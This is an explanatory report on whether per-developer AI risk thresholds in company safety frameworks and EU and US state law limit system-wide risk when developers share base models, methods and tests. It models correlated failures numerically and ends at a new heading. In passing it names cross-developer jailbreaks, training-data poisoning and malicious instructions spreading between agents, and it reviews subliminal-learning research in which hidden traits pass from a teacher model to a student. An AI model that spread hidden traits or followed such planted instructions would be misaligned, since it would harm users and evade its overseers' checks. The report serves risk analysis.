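# Per-developer risk thresholds and system-wide risk when AI developers share methods

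## What do per-developer thresholds limit?

A per-developer threshold is a limit on how capable or how risky an AI model may be, and it applies to one developer or one model without regard to the others. AI companies began to publish such limits in 2023, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that build on them. System-wide risk is the probability and size of harm from all developers' AI systems combined. Whether per-developer thresholds also keep system-wide risk low depends on how many developers there are, how much risk each threshold permits, and whether the developers' systems are likely to fail in the same period for the same reasons. Shared causes of failure are a real possibility because developers build and test their models in much the same ways.

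### How a frontier model reaches its users

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer first trains a base model on a very broad collection of text, code and images. The base model learns to predict how a passage continues, and in doing so acquires much of the knowledge that later makes it useful or dangerous. The developer then turns it into an assistant or agent by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding it for correct solutions and for replies that people prefer, and training it to refuse certain requests. When releasing the model, the developer can add protections around it, such as software that screens questions and answers, or rules about who gets access. A mitigation is any such measure, at any stage, that lowers the probability or severity of harm.

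How much the protections help depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Some developers keep a model on their own servers, while others publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies a model's expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, below 1 for access restricted to approved users, and can exceed 1 for published weights.

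A safety framework is a developer's published policy on thresholds, tests and protections for severe risks. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they test, how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold, and what they commit to do. For example, one company may commit to deleting a model's weights where another would only pause development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these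 frameworks in 2025 and, according to Anterola and colleagues, found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as the highest acceptable level of estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In the paper's example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protections or stop. For example, the threshold might be the level of skill in giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon at which the estimated risk would become unacceptable without further safety measures.

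The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers belong to, reports in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks. They are common because a developer can test what a model can do, whereas estimates of the resulting harm rest on modeling and expert judgment, with little data from past incidents. But capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and on how well society has prepared. Two equally capable models can therefore pose different risks, and the risk from one model can change while the model stays the same.

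Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They see the main advantage of risk thresholds as being more principled, because they refer directly to harm to society and so may help align a company's conduct with society's concerns. A limit stated in deaths or dollars can apply equally to cyberattacks and pathogens, so that a company isn't accidentally strict about one and lax about the other. A company could get the same benefit without a limit by estimating the risks and dividing its safety effort accordingly. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a result, that it was acceptable all along. But a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and someone has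 to decide how many expected deaths a given benefit is worth. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that decision.

Koessler and colleagues argue that how strict a risk limit should be depends on how much it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. A later rule set one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which kept the total allowed risk about the same. All else equal, narrower limits have to be stricter because each covers a smaller part of the whole. Koessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to time, so a limit that covers a shorter period should be stricter. The reasoning seems to extend to developers. A limit on one developer out of ten covers only part of the risk from AI, and if it is as loose as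 a limit that would be tolerable for all ten together, the total risk may exceed what anyone meant to accept.

### From risk tolerance to required protections

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how a limit on risk could govern a developer's daily decisions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other established industries. The framework starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that must not be exceeded, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. Two kinds of measurement then connect the tolerance to a particular model. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, are proxies for the level of danger. Key control indicators, such as the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block, measure how well the mitigations work.

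A risk model ties the three together. It breaks a path to harm into steps and attaches probabilities to them, if necessary by surveying experts: which tasks, for instance, would a model have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by 10 percentage points? Write *k* for the risk indicator, *c* for the control indicator, *T* for the tolerance and *R* for the risk that the risk model assigns to each combination. The condition is then

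$$R(k, c) \le T$$

and any two of the three quantities *k*, *c* and *T* determine the limiting value of the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 percent chance of a certain attack per year, and a model with a given score would raise the chance to 4 percent if it had no safeguards. If safeguards reduce the risk in proportion to the attempts they block, they must block at least 75 percent. A developer that cannot reach the required level must put development on hold until it can, Campos and colleagues write. They add that few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so in practice a developer mostly has to adjust the capabilities.

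The scheme also doesn't clearly limit system-wide risk. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the "aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems", and they hold that regulators should in principle set it. The indicators *k* and *c*, however, describe only one developer's model and safeguards. The sample tolerance is a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that "an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". Here "an LLM" could mean any large language model in the world, which would make the tolerance a limit for society, or only the model under review. A company can check only the narrower limit by itself, and that limit allows every developer the full 10 percent.

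Companies had not adopted tolerances of this kind when Campos and colleagues surveyed their policies in early 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the mitigations it chooses, and that outsiders have difficulty judging whether the choice was reasonable. Adding up the risk that all companies accept is even harder if none of them has quantified its own share.

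### Absolute and marginal risk

Even a precise risk threshold needs a reference point. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a competitor's model. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 2 percent without AI, and a new model would raise it to 5 percent if it were the only one. The model's absolute risk is 3 percentage points. If an equally capable competitor is already on the market and the chance is already 5 percent, the new model might raise it only to 5.5 percent. Its marginal risk against that baseline would be half a percentage point, although its absolute risk would still be 3 points.

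Koessler and colleagues generally prefer limits on the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as criminal attacks on computer networks. They leave open whether to measure the increase against a world without AI or a world with current AI systems, and whether those systems include the company's own earlier models. Several frameworks contain clauses that compare a model with competitors' models, and how much these clauses permit depends on the baseline.

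For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI as the baseline. For each attack route, they calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. AI's contribution is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all routes. They anchor the baseline to an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval is so wide that annual totals could hardly show whether one developer's model had added a billion dollars of harm. The added harm has to be estimated by modeling, and a company estimating it for its own model has no particular need to consider what other companies' models add.

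### The company, the model and the developer

In its safety framework, each company sets thresholds for its own models. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording on cyberattacks in July 2026 and found three different positions. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that helps with major attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company still tests its models for the ability. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic would have no cyberattack threshold to apply to it.

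The companies acknowledge that their own limits cover only part of the problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" and accepts that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that its protections will be effective for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar ones. Anterola and colleagues quote both passages. Neither passage requires the company to tighten its thresholds when another developer enters the field. The international promise behind many of the frameworks has the same narrow scope. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for "severe risks posed by a model or system".

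Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, decides which models pose systemic risk one at a time, based on their capabilities or a decision of the European Commission. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, is presumed to be in this class, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists that figure as under review. Article 55, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to evaluate such models and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level". That phrase arguably leaves room for also considering what a model adds to the risk from all models in Europe.

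The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, takes the narrower approach. Its safety chapter, available in English as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits providers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and to proceed only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. They must also find the "overall systemic risk" acceptable, which in context appears to mean the total across the different kinds of risk from that one model, not the total across the industry. Providers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities or safeguards that users get around. The list of uncertainties doesn't include the presence of other developers.

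Elsewhere, the chapter treats other developers as a source of information. A provider may study the capabilities of other models on the market, use forecasts made jointly with other providers, and consider how its model could interact with other AI systems. But its final decision is still about its own model. Providers also set their own standard for acceptable risk, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observes, though they must set it before deciding on release.

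The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Act's duties for such providers have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It enforces a standard that each provider applies separately to each model.

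The American state laws regulate risk developer by developer. California's Senate Bill 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk, arising from "a frontier developer's" own activities, of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their own frontier models and send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, according to the bill digest on the CalMatters website. A developer therefore has to consider whether its models could contribute materially to a catastrophe, but does not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe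 is once all developers' models are in use.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the official text from the New York State Senate, the legislature writes in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this means each developer's own care, in proportion to the risks it can foresee. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

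California and New York require developers to have and disclose risk frameworks, but the companies set the thresholds in them. Neither state sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" throughout, so readers from economics may suppose that it already deals with risk across developers. In finance, the term means the danger that a whole system breaks down, and it centers on the connections between institutions. For instance, if banks have lent to one another, trouble at one can spread to the others, and if they have all bought the same assets, a single shock can hit many at once.

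The Act defines systemic risk differently from finance. The European Commission's questions and answers on the law describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition in Article 3(65), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale "across the value chain". This means spreading from a model to the products and customers that depend on it, which need not involve a second developer. One very capable model could pose systemic risk under the Act even if no other advanced model existed. A flaw shared by many modest models might be systemic in the financial sense but fall outside the Act's definition. The Code comes closer to the financial idea when it mentions risks that set off chain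 reactions, but only as one feature that a model's risk may have. "System-wide risk" is therefore the safer term for harm from all developers' systems together.

### What developers share

Separate limits for each developer are harder to interpret because developers share at least four things. Several companies may build their products on the same base model, so a defect in it passes to all of them. Developers also follow similar training recipes, meaning the choice and order of data, objectives and methods used to turn computing power into a capable model. Their safety techniques overlap, from training models to refuse dangerous requests to filtering what the models write. And they may rely on the same evaluation suite, the set of tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a dangerous ability that the suite misses could go unnoticed at several companies.

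None of the thresholds described above becomes stricter when more developers adopt the same method or enter the field. If every developer meets its own limit, what limit does that place on the harm they might cause together?

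## How does risk add up across developers?

Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of a severe failure, meaning that their AI system causes or enables some specified large harm. If a regulator sets the per-developer threshold at 1 percent, all five comply. The 1 percent figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple and isn't an estimate for any real company.

### Independent and perfectly correlated failures

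Failures are independent if learning that one developer has failed gives no reason to expect another to fail. Each developer gets through the year safely with probability 0.99, so all five do with probability 0.99^5, or about 95.1 percent. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

The chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01^5, or 10^-10, which amounts to once in ten billion years.

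At the other extreme, the developers' failures are perfectly correlated, so in any year either all five fail or none does. The chance of at least one failure and the chance of five failures are then both 1 percent.

However the failures are related, the chance of at least one can't be lower than the largest individual probability, here 1 percent, or higher than the sum of the individual probabilities, here 5 percent. Independent failures put it close to the upper end. A regulator who wanted to keep the chance of any failure at or below 1 percent could therefore limit each of the five developers to 0.2 percent, without knowing how their failures are correlated. But the chance that all five fail is a hundred million times higher with perfect correlation than with independence, and it can't be determined from information about each developer separately.

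The expected number of failures per year is the sum of the developers' individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. For five developers with a 1 percent annual risk each, it is 0.05, or an average of five failures per century over the long run. Independent failures would mostly come one at a time, about twenty years apart on average, while with perfect correlation all five would come in the same year. If five more developers joined with the same risk, the expected number would double to 0.1 per year. A per-developer threshold of 1 percent therefore permits more expected failures with every developer that enters the field.

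### A common cause behind a tenth of the risk

Real developers presumably lie somewhere between the two extremes. One way to represent this is to split each developer's risk into a part from a common cause and a part of its own. Let the common cause be, for example, a way around the safeguards that works on every company's model. It occurs with probability *c* = 0.1 percent per year, a tenth of each developer's risk, and makes all five fail when it does. Each developer also fails for separate reasons with probability *q*. For the total to stay at 1 percent, *q* must be about 0.9 percent. Then

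$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - (1-c)(1-q)^5 \approx 4.5\%$$

$$P(\text{all five fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

Compared with independent failures, the chance of at least one failure falls only slightly, from 4.9 to 4.5 percent. The chance that all five developers fail rises ten-million-fold, from one in ten billion to one in a thousand. Almost all of that chance comes from *c*, because five separate failures in one year remain extremely unlikely. If the common cause accounted for half of each developer's risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 3.0 percent and the chance of all five failing about 0.5 percent.

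If each developer's risk stays fixed, correlation between their failures lowers the chance that at least one fails and raises the chance that many fail. A modest correlation only slightly reduces the chance of at least one failure but greatly increases the chance of many. People who judged the industry by how often any developer failed would have trouble noticing a common cause of failure until it occurred.

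Adding developers doesn't dilute the risk from a common cause either. With ten developers instead of five, and the same common cause, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 8.7 percent, while the chance that every developer fails stays at 0.1 percent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar result for a fleet of AI agents built on one base model. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the Federal Reserve, writing in their own names, and the paper is preliminary. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, and prove that the shared base model keeps it from falling below a certain level, however large the fleet grows. The developer example has the same property. With a hundred developers, the worst year in a thousand would bring five or six failures on average if they were independent, but a hundred with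 the common cause.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, lists several problems that could affect many developers at once: poisoned data that compromises training at all developers, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) that work on every model, malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and flaws in the nearly universal protocols that connect agents to other software.

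Many of these causes would probably not affect every developer. Suppose the common cause is twice as likely, with probability 0.2 percent, but each developer has an independent 50 percent chance of failing when it occurs. Each developer's risk is still 1 percent, and a tenth of it still comes from the common cause. The chance that all five fail drops to about 0.0065 percent, roughly a fifteenth of the previous figure but still more than half a million times what it would be if all failures were independent. The chance that at least three fail is about 0.1 percent in both versions. The estimate for all five therefore depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to check, while the estimate for most of them is less sensitive to it. Bank regulators use another model, in which a shared economic factor makes all borrowers somewhat more or less likely to default.

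The one-tenth share is also an assumption, and it could be too high or too low. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty when they decide which components in a power plant might fail together, for instance because they have the same manufacturer or maintenance. Uncertainty in this kind of modeling can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure, according to a report by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

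### How harm grows with the number of failures

Whether correlation raises or lowers expected harm depends on how much more harm two failures do than one. The table shows expected harm per year under three rules, with the harm from a single failure counted as one unit.

| How harm grows | Independent | A tenth from a common cause | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure does all the harm | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
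| In proportion to the number of failures | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| With the square of the number | 0.052 | 0.072 | 0.250 |

Under the first rule, a single failure is catastrophic and further failures add no harm. Expected harm depends only on the chance of at least one failure, so it falls when failures are correlated, by almost four fifths in the extreme case. An engineered pandemic is the clearest candidate for this rule. If one developer's safeguards fail and its model gives a group the help it lacked to make and release a contagious pathogen, the pathogen spreads the same way whether or not the other four developers' safeguards would have held. An attacker also needs only one model that provides this help.

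It seems fairly certain that this risk roughly fits the first rule, because the size of an epidemic depends on the pathogen and the public response, not on how many models could have helped. Its probability is less certain. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method for cyberattacks to biological risks, but found too little evidence to support a quantitative floor.

Loss of control over an advanced AI system might also belong here if one escaped system could do irreversible damage. This is less certain, because defenders might contain a single escaped system with help from other developers' AI systems. In that case, the third rule would be the better description, since a joint failure would remove that help.

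Under the second rule, every failure adds the same amount of harm, so expected harm depends only on the number of developers and their individual risks, not on whether their failures are correlated. Consumer fraud is a plausible example, since a victim's loss doesn't usually depend on how many other victims there are. Much ordinary cybercrime probably comes close to fitting this rule too, and Anterola and colleagues add up expected harm across routes of attack on this basis.

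Expected harm may not add up exactly across developers. A criminal who can already use one developer's model gains little when a second developer's safeguards fail, so the second failure may add less harm than the first. In that case, correlation would reduce expected harm somewhat. But correlated failures can also be harder to pay for. An insurer that could cover one failure every twenty years might go bankrupt if five happened at once, and its customers would then suffer losses that single failures would never have caused.

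The third rule makes harm grow with the square of the number of failures, so two simultaneous failures do four times the harm of one, and five do twenty-five times. The choice of the square is arbitrary. Compared with independence, expected harm is 38 percent higher with the common cause and almost five times as high with perfect correlation. The difference is larger if harm rises more sharply. If each of the first two failures did one unit of harm, but three or more together did a thousand because some essential service collapsed, a common cause behind a tenth of the risk would make expected harm about eighteen times as high as under independence.

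Attacks on hospitals, utilities or other essential services could work this way, because a country has a limited number of people who can restore a damaged network. If one hospital loses its computers, others nearby can take its patients, but not if they have all lost theirs too. Similarly, a business that depends on AI agents can replace a failed provider only if another is still working. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that an outage or successful attack at a single shared service could take a substantial fraction of deployed agents offline.

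Financial markets may be another example. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), agents from different firms may converge on the same strategies without any agreement if they have similar base models and overlapping training data. This could cause stronger and faster herding than before, and market movements large enough to threaten the financial system. The paper exaggerates the contrast with people when it calls correlated human behavior always intentional, since investors who panic together have rarely agreed to. Its point about speed is more convincing. If many agents sell at once, each sale lowers the price for the others, so ten agents are likely to cause more than ten times the harm of one.

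In all these examples, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Responders and substitutes eventually run out, but it isn't clear whether that happens after two simultaneous failures, five, or a number the AI industry will never reach. A risk can also start to follow a different rule as harm increases. For example, losses from fraud may grow in proportion until they're large enough to bring down a bank.

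### When sharing changes the individual risks

The comparisons so far held each developer's risk at 1 percent. In practice, developers share a method because it is cheap or effective, and an effective method lowers the risk for everyone who adopts it.

Suppose the five developers, whose failures were independent, all adopt a new safety technique. It halves each developer's risk to 0.5 percent, but the remaining risk comes entirely from flaws in the technique, so they now all fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one failure falls from 4.9 to 0.5 percent, and the expected number of failures halves. If one failure is catastrophic, or if harm is proportional to the number of failures, the technique is clearly an improvement. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, expected harm rises from 0.052 to 0.125 units, even though each developer's own risk has halved. To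 keep expected harm from rising, the technique would have to cut each developer's risk to about 0.2 percent, a reduction of roughly four fifths.

A per-developer threshold would reflect only the improvement, because each of the five companies would correctly report that its own risk had fallen from 1 to 0.5 percent.

Sharing can also raise the risk when somebody is looking for flaws. A flaw that works against five developers' systems is worth more to an attacker than one that works against a single developer's, so attackers have reason to spend more effort on widely used methods. In their analysis of cyberattacks, Nagaraj and Lee find that the floor under the systemic risk rises with the size of the fleet if the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same. In the five-developer example, *c* would then go up as more developers adopt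 the method, and so would the chance that every developer fails, which stayed at 0.1 percent when the number of developers went from five to ten.

### Failures that cause other failures

The common-cause model assumes that developers fail independently of one another, given whether the common cause has occurred. But one developer's failure may cause another's. One company's agent might pass malicious instructions to another company's agent, or attackers who had taken over one company's systems might use them against the others.

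Suppose each failure has a 10 percent chance of causing a failure at each of the other four developers. Counting only this first round of spread, each initial failure causes 0.4 more on average, so the expected number of failures rises from 0.05 to about 0.07 per year. The chance of at least one failure doesn't change, because spread begins only after a developer has failed. But each developer's risk rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent, with the added 0.4 points coming from the other four. A developer that tested only its own model would still estimate its risk at 1 percent and conclude that it had met the threshold.

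Nagaraj and Lee go further and let agents respond to one another continuously. If each agent's behavior depends on the rest of the fleet, total harm is a fixed point, a level at which every agent's behavior is consistent with everyone else's, rather than a sum over the agents. The more the agents defer to their peers, the more this feedback multiplies both the average harm and the lower bound on worst-case harm. If they defer more under stress, they acquire a common factor even without a shared shock. Such a fleet could have correlated failures even if no two agents shared a flaw.

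These are mathematical results about stylized agents. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and calibration to real deployments the central open problem. Evidence from real systems is scarce, partly because the topic is new. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reports finding no earlier study that covered AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents together. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, say that risks from interacting AI systems are difficult to predict by analyzing each system in isolation, which is how developers mostly test them.

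### Growth in use

The example also assumes that each new developer adds its own 1 percent risk and that this figure stays the same from year to year. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how people use the systems.

If the chance of a failure is roughly proportional to use, a developer whose users double would see its annual chance of failure rise from about 1 percent to about 2 percent, even if its model stayed the same. But a new developer that only took customers from existing ones would add nothing to the total. Five developers with a fifth of the market each would have the same expected number of failures as one developer with all of it, so the rule that more developers mean more expected failures would not hold. The rule holds better for risks that exist simply because a capable model exists, such as theft of its weights. Thieves need to steal the weights only once, and each additional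 company that stores such weights gives them another place to try.

Growth can raise the harm from a failure as well as its probability. Nagaraj and Lee express the expected harm from one agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times a "blast radius", which measures how much the action can reach. An agent with access to a million customers' accounts has a larger blast radius than the same agent in a trial with a hundred, but a limit on probability alone would treat the two alike.

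Over ten years at a constant 1 percent per year, the chance that at least one of five independent developers fails is about 39 percent. If the common cause accounts for a tenth of the risk, that chance is about 37 percent, and the chance that the common cause itself occurs during the decade is about 1 percent. But Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI systems don't have the steady failure rates that engineers assign to pumps and valves. Developers retrain and replace models frequently, and an advanced system may fail in ways its designers hadn't considered. A one-year figure is therefore a poor guide to risk over the next ten years.

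### Uncertainty about the 1 percent

Nobody can measure a 1 percent yearly chance of an event that has never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating the likelihood of such events in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data don't support precise values. A developer's "1 percent" might then mean anything from 0.3 to 3 percent, or an even wider range.

Errors in developers' risk estimates cancel out across developers if the errors are independent, since some risks turn out higher than estimated and others lower. But developers who all estimate their risk in the same way, for instance with the same tests, may all be wrong in the same direction.

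Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the five developers' shared estimation method is sound and each developer's true annual risk is only 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the method has missed something and each developer's true risk is 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent. Suppose also that failures are independent given the true risk. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 4.2 percent, close to the 4.9 percent that would apply if each developer's risk were known to be 1 percent. But the chance that all five fail is about 6 in 10 million, more than six thousand times what it would be with a known risk of 1 percent. Shared ignorance about the risk therefore changes these probabilities in nearly the same way as a shared flaw in the systems.

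Sharing a method of estimating risk also changes what people should conclude from the first failure. If the risk were known to be 1 percent and failures were independent, one developer's failure would be no reason to worry more about the other four. With a shared method that may be wrong, a failure makes it about 91 percent likely that the method was wrong, and each of the other developers now has about an 8 percent chance of failing in the following year. Regulators who reviewed only the company that failed would miss this increased risk at the other four.

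### Open problems in adding up AI risks

The calculations need an estimate of each developer's risk, the share that comes from common causes, and a rule for how harm grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field has barely settled how to add up the different risks of a single model. The Oxford-led paper compares standard risk management with current AI practice and lists unresolved questions at each stage.

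Established industries combine individual risks into an overall judgment about whether a system is acceptable. Their methods range from weighted sums to calculations that allow for interdependencies. Some also let a company accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Under their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues report that the step of combining the results is often absent or implicit. Little research has examined whether the established methods would work for frontier AI. The risks include financial losses, deaths, erosion of trust and violations of rights, and some are much easier to quantify than others. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

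Adding up risk across developers avoids one of these difficulties, because the estimates can all cover the same kind of harm, such as deaths from biological attacks. But the estimates must be comparable between companies, and companies don't apply their thresholds consistently. They must also cover rare, severe events for which historical data are sparse or absent. Ziosi and colleagues write that asking experts for estimates may be necessary in such cases, though researchers have hardly explored how well this works for frontier AI. Experts who have read the same papers may also share the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

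Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to conceptualize risk so that it remains "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation", which is close to the question of system-wide risk. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that experts apparently agree on what to do but organizations have not put it into practice. That classification seems optimistic, because the same paper finds no consensus on how risk models should capture interdependencies. Without a way to capture them, nobody can say whether the share of risk that developers have in common is closer to a hundredth or a half.

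## Do models from different developers fail together?

Nobody has recorded enough severe AI failures to measure how often several developers have them in the same period. Researchers have instead measured how often models from different companies get the same test questions wrong. This happens far more often than it would if the models' errors were independent. It is less clear how much of the overlap comes from shared methods and how much from some questions being hard for every model.

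### Shared data and base models

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will therefore run on a few similar models and have the same security vulnerabilities and biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these models as single points of failure. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can cause harm in all these sectors.

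A flaw in one popular model affects that developer's customers. For several developers' models to fail together, the separately trained models must have something in common, which could be their training data, for example. Base models learn from largely overlapping collections of text and may increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share vulnerabilities even if they look independent.

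Some models from different companies are versions of the same model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can adapt it and release the result under their own names. With closed models, outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports on one model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Both models were wrong on about 22 percent of the questions in a large test, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, so a customer who used both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, but separate training could hardly produce such a match.

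### Traits passed on through distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but a developer can also use a competitor's model as the teacher. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because companies have little reason to disclose it. A student may copy mistakes in the teacher's answers, and it can also acquire traits that don't visibly appear in the training data.

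Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba.

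They also gave a mathematical argument for why the effect might depend on a shared base model. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions learning to imitate the teacher on any data moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the student becomes more like the teacher in other respects too. The researchers mostly failed to pass traits between models with different starting weights. If the effect strictly required a shared base model, hidden traits could spread between companies only where one had built on the other's model or both had built on a third.

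Later experiments found that a common base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two student models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

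Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied one shared property at a time in small research models: the starting weights, the order of the training data, the data themselves, the size and the architecture. Some transfer remained in every case, though usually much less. In one model family, 97 percent of the students that shared the teacher's base model ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 percent did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity and part of that direction is specific to each model, so a different model picks up only some of the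 trait.

Experiments with number sequences may understate how easily traits pass between different companies' models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested. Outside companies can get complete probabilities most easily from models whose weights are public, so these models are probably the most effective teachers of unintended traits.

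These experiments used harmless preferences, mostly for animals, and Tang and colleagues worked mostly on very small models. The experiments show one way a hidden flaw could pass from one developer's model to another's, but not how often a dangerous flaw would spread this way.

### Agreement on wrong answers

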